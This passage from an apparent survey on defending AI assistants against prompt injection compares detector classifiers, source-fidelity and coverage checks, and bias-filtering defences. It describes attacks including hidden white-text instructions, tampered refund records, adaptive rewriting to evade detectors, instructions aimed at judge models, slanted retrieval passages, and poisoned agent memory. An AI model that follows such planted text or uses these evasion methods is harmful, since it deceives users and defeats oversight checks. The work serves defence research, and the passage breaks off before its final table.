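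A classifier that reacts to such words has the same weakness as a list of urgent words, but developers can't inspect it by reading it as they would a list. They can try adding harmless look-alikes to the training data. *PIDS-Bench* found that this nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style as the additions, but not on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Even at the most favourable threshold, the best of the three detectors the researchers trained still flagged about 23% of the public prompts on average. The researchers chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

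### Missed attacks with near-zero scores

A deployer could send borderline texts to a person or a stronger model, but this would catch a classifier's mistakes only if they had middling scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether they do in ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2. It set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. In every test with enough misses to measure, the missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less, so reviewing borderline cases would have caught very few of them.

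A common quality measure, *calibration error*, hides this problem. It is the average gap between a detector's scores and the actual frequency of attacks among texts with those scores. On scams and misinformation planted in emails and tables, one Prompt Guard 2 detector had a seemingly good calibration error of 0.062. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, so the average attack scored only about 0.09. The dataset had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a program that scored every text as zero would have done almost as well as the detector, with an error of 60/838, or about 0.07.

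To find the cause, Biswas separately varied whether the instruction used harmful wording and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The scores depended mainly on the wording. A program that rewrote the attacks as innocuous prose, without access to the detectors' internals, raised the miss rate to nearly 100%.

All three detectors also missed planted instructions that only changed the form of the answer, such as writing it in a cipher or another language. A user would notice such a change, so these misses matter less for detecting deception than the detectors' low scores on planted scams and misinformation.

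### Detection as hard as spotting a lie

Attackers can avoid harmful wording by writing what looks like normal business correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting. The email claimed that the assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to an external service. In testing, the attack succeeded 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

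According to OpenAI, systems that screen inputs don't usually catch attacks this developed. It writes that detection for such systems becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context. The comparison fits the example because whether the assistant had authorisation depends on the company, not the email. OpenAI doesn't give detection rates. It uses the argument to recommend limiting the damage that manipulation can do.

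Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, measured this difficulty in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). They built 90 cases in three simulated environments: a company's internal assistant, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. In each case the attacker tampers with the task the user requested instead of giving the agent a new one. For example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the marketplace's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99.

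For each case, the researchers wrote up to six kinds of planted text meant to cause the same harmful result. They tested the attacks on five language models, with and without DRIFT, a defence in which a language model finds and removes suspicious passages before the agent receives them. The table shows the attacks' average success rate when DRIFT was used only to remove passages.

| What the planted text targets | In the refund example, the text... | No defence | After detection and removal |
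|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's objective | orders the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rules | invents a policy of adding repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | predicts a chargeback if the refund is lower | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | claims that the system can't process less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Observations | claims that the recorded amount leaves out an allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
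| Current state | gives the higher amount as the authorised refund | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Removal cut the success of attacks on the objective by 84%, but of attacks on observations by only 23% and of attacks on state by 35%. In the two models the researchers examined in detail, the defence completely removed 78% to 85% of the planted objectives but only 26% to 34% of the false observations and states. When these false statements got through, the agents followed them about as often as they did without a defence. The gap remained when the researchers rewrote the attacks to evade a different detector.

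A false statement about the current state is hard to detect because it looks like the data the agent needs. "The authorized refund total is $1,074.99" would be an ordinary line in an accurate record, so a classifier can't tell that it's false without checking the real record.

The benchmark measures what agents do, so it only partly tests for deceptive answers. In 52 cases the harm is a wrong value, such as a refund amount, and in the other 38 it is misleading text, such as an email or a note explaining a decision. Every user request also specifies which source decides the matter. Real requests rarely do, so these attacks might succeed more often in practice.

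### Good results on one benchmark and poor results on another

A detector's published score can depend heavily on the test. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform that runs the same defences on many benchmarks. Its own attacks have realistic goals, two of which are to deceive the user by saying that a subscription has expired or that a system has failed. The table shows how often attacks succeed against four detectors that screen incoming text, with a small open model as the assistant.

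| Detector | SEP, an existing benchmark | PIArena's 13 datasets | PIArena's datasets, attacks rewritten | Planted disinformation | Task score without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 56% | 99% | 81% | 0.74 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 30% | 92% | 74% | 0.66 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 27% | 79% | 81% | 0.72 |
| DataSentinel | 29% | 26% | 45% | 44% | 0.55 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.15 |

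PromptGuard and PIGuard stopped every attack on SEP but let through more than a quarter of those on PIArena's datasets. The same unmodified attacks got past PIGuard in 15% of cases on a set of short passages and in 80% on long government reports. Attention Tracker's numbers were low because it blocked so much harmless text that the assistant could hardly do its job.

The disinformation column covers the attack closest to a deceptive answer. The attacker plants false passages, which need not contain instructions, and the assistant uses them to answer a factual question. PIGuard made no difference, and PromptGuard made little. Geng and colleagues conclude that all the defences they tested were ineffective in this setting. That is slightly too strong for DataSentinel, which roughly halved the success rate, although it lowered the score on the same questions from 0.91 to 0.80 when there was no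 attack.

### Adaptive attackers and the judge as a target

An adaptive attacker rewrites the attack until it gets past the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to make a model break its rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The study covered several kinds of defence, not just classifiers. The researchers assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

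PIArena's rewritten attacks suggest that evading a detector can take few resources. A model with only four billion parameters rewrote the attacks, using nothing from the defended system except its responses. Part of the increase in successful attacks came from stronger attacks in general, since the success rate without any detector also rose from 56% to 99%. But the rewriting also reduced the share of otherwise successful attacks that PIGuard stopped, from about half to about a fifth.

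Rewriting depends on feedback, and an attacker who plants text in an email normally can't see the resulting summary. They can get feedback by testing the wording on their own account with the same product, or on a downloaded copy of the detector if it's public.

Repeated attempts can also overcome a defence that stops most attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. An automated attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures measure the model's own resistance, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails has the same advantage against a separate classifier.

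Using a language model as the judge adds another weakness, because the judge reads text that the attacker wrote. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a guard model is itself open to injection. In Pandey and Bhujang's work, planted text misled the model that classified log entries. Biswas found that a language model used as a judge, like the small detectors, missed instructions without harmful wording. The judge could also be influenced by instructions in the text, which the small detectors can't follow.

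A judge that reads only the assistant's answer is somewhat better protected, because the attacker's words reach it only if the assistant repeats them. The attacker needs one text that both misleads the assistant and makes it write something that sways the judge. This is harder but still possible, because the assistant may copy a sentence from the source word for word.

### What classifiers still stop

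The reason to keep classifiers is that many attackers don't adapt. Narisetty and colleagues prefer controls outside the model, but they accept that some defences of this kind keep the success rates of non-adaptive attacks low and are useful as one layer among several. When Geng and colleagues used a standard attack template that combines well-known tricks, it succeeded in 72% of cases without a defence, 25% with PromptGuard and 22% with PIGuard. In the task-tampering benchmark, removal lowered the average success rate over all attacks from 17.0% to 6.6%, and agents still completed 98% of their tasks when there was no attack.

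The scans of the public web by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google also found mainly crude attacks of the type classifiers catch, though phrase searches are more likely to find those. Someone who plants the same crude text on thousands of pages is unlikely to test it against each company's filter, so a classifier can remove much of this traffic and leave fewer cases for more resource-intensive checks.

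How useful this is depends on what happens after a flag. When attacks are rare, most flags are false alarms, so withholding the whole summary each time would mostly block harmless summaries. Removing only the suspicious passage from the incoming email is less disruptive, because the assistant can still summarise the rest. However, the defence in the task-tampering benchmark also removed legitimate content in 1.1% to 4.8% of runs. If a genuine warning from the user's bank is removed, the summary will omit it and give the user a false picture of the inbox, even though no attacker was involved.

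## Checking an answer against its sources

Unlike a classifier, a fidelity check has access to the sources the assistant used to write its answer. For example, it can compare the refund an agent proposes with the refund the marketplace's order record allows. Researchers developed these checks mainly to find hallucinations in summaries and document-based answers, but they can also catch deceptive answers, because planted text often makes the assistant write something that contradicts the legitimate source or doesn't appear in it.

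### The check step by step

In an invented example, a furniture supplier emails a customer: "Thank you for ordering 40 chairs. We will deliver them on 3 March, and you can pay on delivery. Our price has risen from £60 to £75 per chair. You can cancel free of charge until 20 February." The supplier wants the customer to miss the increase, so it has also hidden a line in white text that gives the price as unchanged. The customer asks an assistant for a summary and gets: "Your order of 40 chairs will arrive on 3 March. The price is still £60 per chair, and you pay on delivery."

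The checker first splits the summary into *claims*, statements that can each be true or false on their own. This summary has four, about the quantity, the delivery date, the price and the payment. Splitting shows which claim failed, but it doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that a detector passed most summaries when it judged them whole, and caught many more faulty ones when it judged them in segments. Larger models seem to need splitting less. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, got slightly better results from GPT-4o on whole summaries than on separate claims, though they used different prompts for the two.

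Next, the checker finds the passages that bear on each claim. It can take in a short email whole, but a long document can exceed what a detector can process. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), three of the four detectors received only a truncated source, so a correct claim from the last page of a report could look invented. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tried a detector that examines a model's internal attention patterns. It couldn't process 14% to 22% of the answers because their sources were too long.

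The checker then judges each claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful to a document if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to that document. A claim fails if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or can't be verified from it. Three of the claims about the chairs pass, but the £60 price fails because the visible text contradicts it.

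Chen and colleagues combine the judgements by giving the whole answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. One false sentence therefore fails a summary, which suits a security check, but the risk of wrongly failing an accurate summary grows with the number of claims. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, independently of each other, it would fail about 40% of accurate ten-claim summaries (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

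Finally, the software blocks the summary, corrects it, or shows it with the failed claim marked. Blocking also withholds the three correct claims from the customer. Correcting could mean deleting the price claim or asking the assistant for a new summary. The new summary should use only the visible text, because the hidden line could mislead the assistant again. Marking the claim is the mildest option and directs the customer to the email, which contains the real price.

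### Support and coverage

Two numbers describe how well a summary matches its source:

support = claims in the answer that the source backs / all claims in the answer

coverage = key facts of the source that the answer states / all key facts of the source

The supplier's email has five key facts: the quantity, the delivery date, payment on delivery, the price rise and the cancellation deadline. The table compares the summary above with two others, using only the visible text as the source.

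| Summary | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "Your order of 40 chairs will arrive on 3 March. The price is still £60 per chair, and you pay on delivery." | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| "Your order of 40 chairs will arrive on 3 March, and you pay on delivery." | 3/3 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
| "Your 40 chairs will arrive on 3 March. They now cost £75 each instead of £60, and you can cancel free of charge until 20 February." | 4/4 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |

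The second summary helps the supplier nearly as much as the first. Every claim in it passes the check, but the customer still doesn't learn that the order will cost £600 more. It differs from the honest summary in the last row only in coverage.

The same problem occurs with ordinary summaries. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that very short summaries tend to score well on faithfulness because they say little, so it averages faithfulness with a score for completeness. An average is useful for ranking models but risky as a filter. It would give the second summary 80% and the honest one 90%, so a 75% threshold would pass both. A deployer who cares about omissions needs a separate threshold for coverage.

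### How often current checkers are wrong

Most published tests measure whether the sources support an answer. They often report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty answers a checker flags and the share of faithful answers it passes, on which guessing scores 50%.

Checkers were fairly weak until recently. Tamber and colleagues tested specialised detectors and general models such as GPT-4o on four collections of summaries, and none averaged 78%. On FaithBench, whose summaries were chosen because earlier detectors disagreed about them, the best reached 68.8%. They raised this to 84.0% by showing the model nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. Even then, it missed 74 of 396 faulty summaries and flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. A newly arrived email has no annotated summaries, so this method is better for comparing models than for protecting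 users.

Later models do better without such help. Si and colleagues tested checkers on 12 tasks, mostly with single claims, and scored them by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 76.1 and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. Their FaithLens, a small eight-billion-parameter model, scored 86.4. Checking 1,200 claims cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with FaithLens.

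The newest results come from Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They tested checkers on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked every statement that conflicts with the source or has no support in it. About 35% of the answers contained such a statement. Each checker received the whole answer with its source and gave a single verdict. In the table, gpt-6-sol is a general-purpose language model, and the other two are *decision models*, which choose among fixed verdicts and give a probability for each, without writing text. The cost per million answers is scaled up from the cost of the test.

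| Checker | Faulty answers missed | Faithful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost per million answers | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $4,100 | 2.0 seconds |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $34 | 0.3 seconds |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $83 | 0.3 seconds |

The three checkers have almost equal balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in a product. On a million faithful summaries, pplx would raise 32,000 false alarms and gpt-6-sol 288,000. A deployer who blocks flagged summaries could probably tolerate only pplx's false-alarm rate, but pplx would miss nearly a third of the faulty summaries. As with phishing filters, very few flags would point to an attack. But a fidelity check also catches the assistant's honest mistakes, and users benefit from those flags too.

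Two checkers can do slightly better than one. Passing pplx's least confident verdicts to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, still at a few percent of gpt-6-sol's cost. Liu and colleagues chose the best setting on the same answers they tested, but choosing it on separate answers lowered the result by at most about half a point. Passing uncertain cases to another judge works less well with gpt-6-sol, because its stated confidence is seldom low. Across all the kinds of error in the study, its stated confidence was at least 90% in 69% of its mistakes.

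Some of the measured error comes from the benchmarks themselves. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators for their own collection and found that a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, while two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so they collected up to six judgements for each answer. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of their test data because other researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

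Summaries and long sources are harder than these averages suggest. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes detectors trained on the internal states of a model that processes the source and the answer. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries and 0.86 to 0.88 on texts written from structured data, and answer length didn't explain the gap. Chen and colleagues tested checkers on question answering, with sources of up to 94,000 characters. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found. A perfect checker scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on sources over 5,000. The other checkers' scores fell by 0.12 to 0.23.

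None of these benchmarks includes an attacker, so the figures apply to honest mistakes. One result suggests that some deceptive answers might be easier to catch. Chen and colleagues trained a model that scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written false answers on request, but only about 0.67 on errors that models had made on their own. An assistant that obeys planted text also writes falsehoods on request. However, an attacker can choose a small, plausible falsehood and try several.

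### Checking against what a reader can see

Whether a source check catches the fake security alert in Gemini's summaries depends on which version of the email the checker receives. The HTML that Figueroa published contains the whole warning word for word, so a checker finds full support for the alert in the raw HTML but none in the visible message.

The supplier's email differs slightly because its raw text contains both prices. A checker that looks for the passage closest to the claim finds the hidden line and passes the £60. One that also looks for contradictions finds the visible £75 and rejects the £60. The council page with the charge for bin collections has the same conflict. Nothing in the raw text contradicts the fake alert, so even a thorough search won't catch that attack.

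A program can inspect the formatting to work out which text is visible. Figueroa suggests removing text with a size of zero, full transparency or a white colour, but such rules are as easy to evade as other lists. A more robust method is to render the message as a person would see it and extract the text from an image of it. In the peer review experiments, planted white text was missing from page images, and an image would also expose the altered font. Rendering takes extra computing, and text recognition can misread a correct amount, making it look like an error.

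Figueroa advises AI providers to strip invisible text before the model receives it. If that works, the alert never gets into the summary. The fidelity check is for cases where stripping fails, so it shouldn't use the same software to decide what is visible. A checker built on Saxton's text extractor, for example, would have accepted the council page's hidden text as visible.

Some invisible text is legitimate. Web pages include image descriptions for blind readers, and newsletters often hide a line that appears only as a preview in the inbox. A summary that draws on either would fail a check against the visible text. This matters little to most users, because they couldn't have found the statement in the message anyway.

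### Whether the sender may speak for Google

An attacker who knows about the visible-text rule can put the warning in the email's visible text. If the email says that the recipient's Gmail password has been compromised, a summary that repeats the claim is fully supported by the email. Under Si and colleagues' definition, the claim is true according to the document, but the user needs to know whether Google would confirm it.

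The assistant can attribute a claim to its source. "The sender claims that your Gmail password has been compromised" is accurate whoever sent the email, and it tells the reader where the claim comes from. A fidelity check can enforce this by failing any summary that states a sender's claim as fact. Figueroa similarly recommends that providers visually separate the assistant's own text from quoted material and let users ask why a line is there.

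A stricter check tests whether the source has authority over the subject. The furniture supplier is an authority on the price of its chairs, but not on the state of the customer's mailbox. The checker needs a list of subjects and the sources it accepts for each. A statement about a Google account would have to come from Google's own records, and a request from the IT desk would have to come from the IT desk's real address. This check would reject all three of the invented warnings that refer the user to a fake message from the IT desk, including the calm one that no word list would match.

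*PolicyGuard* (2026) tests a rule of this kind in simulated airline customer service. One model handles the customer's request, and a second model, the verifier, checks whether airline policy allows it. The verifier is told to trust only values that the software's tools have confirmed, whatever the customer claims. In one attack, the simulated customer claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request. In another, the customer claimed that the required steps were complete. The paper credits the rule with blocking changes that the first model would have accepted. The test covered only 24 tasks, in a setting where a database can settle such questions.

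The method helps less where no such record exists. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's account can write from the right address about a subject the supplier may speak on, such as its new bank details. The checker would need the old details or a phone call. On the open web there is often no accepted authority, as with the BBC reporter's page about hot dogs. Geng and colleagues conclude from their disinformation test that models and defences can't verify whether the information they receive is correct, and they call for checks on content and safeguards in the surrounding system.

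### Finding what a summary leaves out

The one-sided camera summary and the log summary that omits the attack can both pass a support check. A summary that reports only the praise for a camera's lens is accurate, provided it doesn't claim that the reviews are positive overall. The log summary describes the entries as "mainly" backups and staff sign-ins, which is true if those make up most of the log. It leaves out the failed logins, the successful login that followed and the large transfer. If these five items are the key facts, the log summary has 100% support and 40% coverage.

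That 40% depends on someone having chosen five key facts and included the failed logins among them. A checker that measured importance by volume would help the attacker, because the whole attack, including its 300 failed logins, makes up only about 1.5% of a log of 20,000 entries. If it treated every fact in the log as key, it would fail every summary, because even an honest one leaves out thousands of them.

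Weights can express what matters. If the answer states some of the key facts, and each fact k has a weight w_k, then:

weighted coverage = sum of w_k over the facts stated / sum of w_k over all key facts

Suppose the price rise in the supplier's email has a weight of 5, the cancellation deadline 3, and the other three facts 1 each, for a total of 11. Coverage falls from 60% to 3/11, or 27%, for the summary that leaves out the price, and rises from 80% to 10/11, or 91%, for the honest summary. The gap is now wide enough to set a threshold between them. But a customer who needs the chairs for a wedding on 4 March might give the delivery date the highest weight, and the checker can't account for the wedding unless the customer mentions it.

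In a narrow field, experts can list in advance what an answer must include. Every invoice summary should state the payee, the amount and the due date. Every log summary should mention runs of failed logins, new administrator accounts and large outgoing transfers, or confirm that the log has none. The list is crude, but an attacker can't change it by writing to the log, and software can search the log for most of these events without a language model.

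For general email and web pages, a language model has to choose the key facts itself. It should choose them from the visible text before it receives the answer, so that the facts the answer includes don't influence its choice. How well this works is an open question. The benchmarks described above mark false and unsupported statements but not omissions, so their error rates don't measure coverage.

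When an answer fails on coverage, the software can insert the missing fact, since there is no sentence to delete. For example, it can quote "Our price has risen from £60 to £75 per chair" under the summary. This is less drastic than blocking the answer, and a false alarm only gives the user an extra line to read.

### Attacks on the checker

A fidelity checker, like a judge that screens incoming emails, has to process text that an attacker controls, and the attacker can plant instructions in that text to approve the answer.

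Researchers have already attacked automated fact-checkers, which are similar systems that look up passages about a claim and have a language model judge the claim against them. *ADMIT* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant a passage that produces the verdict they want. The attacker has a language model write the passage and tests it on a stand-in for the real checker. If the verdict doesn't change, the model revises the passage based on the previous attempts. The models rarely refused to write these passages. The planted passage has to compete with any genuine passages the fact-checker finds, whereas an attacker who sends an email writes the entire source.

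*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) studies a defence that detects contaminated passages, using a small classifier as the checker and an attacker who didn't know about the defence. According to the paper, an informed attacker could evade it by copying the vocabulary of the other passages. The paper also predicts that language models would be better than the small classifier at spotting a planted passage, because they can compare passages with each other, but easier to manipulate, because they follow instructions.

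Giving the checker only visible text keeps it from obeying hidden instructions, so the attacker has to persuade it with text the user might also read. A decision model can't write anything the attacker dictates, but it can still pick the wrong verdict, as the log classifiers with fixed output formats did. If the assistant and the checker are different models, a planted text has to work on both, although a cover story that convinces one may well convince the other.

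### Cheaper substitutes

An output filter without access to the source will miss some deceptive answers, as the two invoices with the same answer show. The fidelity check catches invented claims, to the extent that the checker is accurate and the source is truthful. Catching omissions also requires the coverage test.

A filter that only counts the words an answer shares with its source can score false answers higher than correct ones. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* tested three detectors based on overlap, using HaluEval. In question answering and dialogue, the false answers overlapped with the source more than the correct ones, because ChatGPT had written them to sound relevant. In the chair example, the false answer "The price is still £60 per chair" shares nearly all its content words with the email, while the correct answer "They'll be dearer this time" shares none.

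Stripping hidden text from the input takes little effort and is worthwhile, but it does not remove visible planted text or prevent false reassurance based on a cover story in a log.

For single values, a deployer can avoid the problem by not letting the model write them. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a program works out a verdict and proves it correct, and a language model then explains it to the user. Planted text can make the model report the opposite. The developer can strengthen the model's instructions, monitor the verdict it restates, or print the proven verdict directly. Monitoring can fail because the attacker may get the model to state the correct verdict and then argue for the reverse in the same answer. An assistant that summarises invoices could print the price directly from the invoice field. The customer would then see £75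 per chair even if the model's summary called the price unchanged.

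## Misleading answers in which every statement is true

Fidelity and coverage checks take the sources as given, so they can't correct for who chose them. If someone has placed five favourable articles where an assistant will find them, an accurate and complete summary of all five can still leave the user believing what that person wanted. Better records can expose a false source, such as the invoice for work nobody did, but not a source that contains only true statements.

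### Epistemic Bias Injection

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) built an attack of this kind on *retrieval-augmented generation*. In these systems, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives the best matches (five in this study) to a language model. Many collections draw on the open web, so an attacker can add to them by publishing. The attacker in this study can't change existing passages, the retriever or the model.

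One example is the question of whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The normal answer describes an established safety record based on extensive trials. After the attack, the answer becomes that the vaccine is generally considered safe but has raised concerns among some experts.

To measure slant, the researchers convert each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They take several passages that discuss the same question from different positions. Because the topic is fixed, they expect the embeddings to differ mainly in the position taken. Principal component analysis finds the direction u along which the embeddings vary most:

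u = the unit vector that maximises Var(E·u)

Each row of E is the embedding of one passage. The *polarization score* of any passage d, with embedding e(d), is then:

PS(d) = u · e(d)

The score is the passage's position on a line from opposition to support. The method needs no labels, and which end means support is arbitrary. GPT-5.2 rated 350 passages on a seven-point scale from opposing to supporting, and the ranking by score agreed closely with its ratings (an average rank correlation of 0.91). The bias an attack causes is the change in the average score of the retrieved passages, or in the score of the answer.

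The attacker also uses a language model, which writes eight passages with different views on a question. The attacker scores them and picks the most extreme. The model then writes ten new passages that take the same position with different evidence and wording, under instructions to stay factually correct, and the attacker publishes them.

Wu and Saxena tested this on 452 controversial questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages. At least 86% of the planted passages were highly relevant to the question and slanted in the intended direction. On Reddit discussions, which left less room for disagreement, the figure was 44% to 50%. An unprotected retriever missed between 15% and 98% of the relevant genuine passages it would otherwise have found, depending on how many passages the attacker planted.

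The answers shifted with the passages, and the shift grew as the attacker planted more of them. The effect was similar in Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, even though the models were prompted to think critically.

Fact-checking would have favoured the attacker. WikiCheck, an automated tool that compares sentences with Wikipedia, could not label about 70% of the planted sentences true or false, and the same was true of the genuine ones. Of the rest, it supported 73% to 79% of the planted sentences but only 63% of the genuine ones. It labelled the remaining 21% to 27% of the planted sentences false, so the test doesn't prove that every planted statement was true. Wu and Saxena attribute the false labels partly to the tool's errors and partly to sentences that appear false out of context.

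They also argue that detectors that look for planted instructions fail because the passages don't contain any. They did not test this, but two later studies tested such detectors on similar attacks.

### A filter based on slant

Wu and Saxena's defence, BiasDef, uses the polarization score to filter passages before the model receives them. The retriever collects 20 candidates. BiasDef then tries different relevance thresholds, each of which splits the candidates into a more relevant and a less relevant group. It picks the threshold at which the groups' polarization scores differ most, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It discards the more relevant group and passes the five best passages from the rest to the model.

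Discarding the most relevant passages can work because an attacker's passages must outrank genuine ones to reach the model. The researchers prove that if every planted passage outranks the genuine ones, the best threshold separates the two groups exactly. Errors occur when planted and genuine passages are similarly relevant.

The next table compares BiasDef with three methods that rerank passages for variety. Its last column, calculated from the ratios the researchers report, shows how far answers shifted compared with an unprotected system.

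| Defence | How it chooses passages | Remaining shift in answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | By relevance | 100% |
| BRRA | Combines searches with altered versions of the question | 95% |
| MMR | Penalises passages similar to those already chosen | 68% |
| SMART | Also considers contradictions between passages | 60% |
| BiasDef | Removes the group with a distinct slant | 16% |

With BiasDef, about one in five of the passages the model received still came from the attacker when the attacker planted five or ten passages. BiasDef also lowered recall of relevant passages from 0.64 to 0.56 when there was no attack.

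An attacker could soften the slant to avoid detection, but Wu and Saxena argue that this would also weaken the effect. They say that avoiding this trade-off would require precise knowledge of the genuine passages, which they assume the attacker lacks. That assumption is less realistic on the open web, where an attacker can run the same search and read the results.

### Instruction-free attacks on research agents

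*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that defences built to separate instructions from data do not work against attacks that consist only of data. In one example, an attack called WARP changed about 13 words on a page that agents already retrieved often. The final reports cited the page in 38% to 51% of runs.

The review also says that perplexity filters, safety classifiers and paraphrasing had "zero recall" against manipulation at the level of meaning. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as a string of random characters. The review cites *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested defences against product listings and web pages written to make a language model rank them highly. Recall in that paper was close to zero for two of the three defences. The perplexity filter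 caught 2.8% of one type of attack and 5.4% of another, and the safety classifier caught 0.2% and 0.3%.

The claim is wrong about paraphrasing, at least for the current version of the paper. Paraphrasing rewrites every listing and flags none, so recall is a poor measure of it. In a test on 120 queries, it blocked about as many successful attacks as the paper's own defence, but it pushed at least 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for that defence.

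These attacks weren't truthful either, since some included invented testimonials. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) is more relevant because it tested rewrites that preserve the facts. A perplexity filter removed eight manipulated documents from the top five results, but four others took their place, and 341 remained.

In *Lazy Grounding*, which the review also cites, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. An agent asked for the official Best Picture winner, for example, might find a page about the film that was first announced by mistake. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, as the review correctly reports, and the largest drop was 17.3 points. Accuracy rose in one combination, apparently because the documents also contained useful clues.

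A fidelity check can catch the agent's answer in that example because the answer is false. The page supports a claim about the first announcement, not about the official winner. Prompting one agent to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported modestly reduced how often it gave the neighbouring answer, from 20.7% to 14.3%. Epistemic Bias Injection is harder to check because the one-sided answer does follow from its sources.

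### Biased comments in an assistant's memory

Personal assistants keep notes between conversations, so a slanted source can influence an answer long after the assistant read it. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) tested this on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. The user has it summarise popular social media discussions every day. The attacker posts comments that respond to a discussion and then drift to an opinion about something else, such as a brand or a politician. The comments contain no instructions.

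When the user later asked about that subject, six smaller models gave the attacker's view in 97.9% of answers on average, compared with 17.9% without an attack. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 91.0% and 41.8%.

For this to happen, the user also had to install the attacker's "skill", an add-on that tells the agent how to write the summaries. The attacker marked the comments with a statistical pattern in the choice of synonyms. The skill told the agent to save only comments with that pattern and to note which future decisions they were relevant to. Without these two rules, one model gave the attacker's view in only 3% to 22% of answers. In three of the four subject categories, that was less often than with no attack.

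A smaller test with real Reddit discussions isolates the effect of selection. When the agent's memory was empty, 45.0% of answers leaned in the chosen direction. This rose to 55.0% when the agent stored a summary of all the comments, and to 73.3% when it kept only those that took that side. Nobody had planted anything in these discussions, so choosing among genuine opinions was enough to shift the answers.

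Checks on the incoming comments were ineffective. A language model that looked for malicious instructions flagged 7 of the attacker's 7,000 comments. When the researchers put an explicit instruction in front of each comment, the model flagged all 7,000.

Seo and colleagues therefore proposed a filter that examines each note as the agent saves it and removes those with a biased opinion that could influence a decision. Using GPT-4.1, it caught 82.1% of the planted notes overall, but the rate varied by subject:

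| Subject of the notes | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Politicians | 98.4% |
| Celebrity rumours | 91.4% |
| Advertising | 69.3% |
| Political issues | 63.0% |

The filter also flagged 5.6% of 1,000 harmless comments. The researchers had chosen neutral ones, so this rate doesn't show how often the filter would flag sincere opinions. Like a planted comment, a friend's honest recommendation of a brand is a one-sided opinion that could influence a decision, and the filter has no information about which comments were planted. It could well remove many notes the user wants to keep.

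### Comparing independent sources

Comparing sources works well against a claim that most of them contradict. Luo and colleagues tested this with a research agent that compared invented products in 20 categories. When an attacker published three pages calling the third-best product the best overall, the agent recommended that product in at most 6% of runs.

A subtler attack, called agenda seeding, worked better. One page was a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but introduced an invented measurement, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. The other two pages reported that the attacker's product ranked first on it. All three pages contained false information, but they included no instructions and never claimed that the product was best overall. Other sources didn't contradict them because none mentioned the measurement.

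The table shows the results for two models, with 160 runs for each figure.

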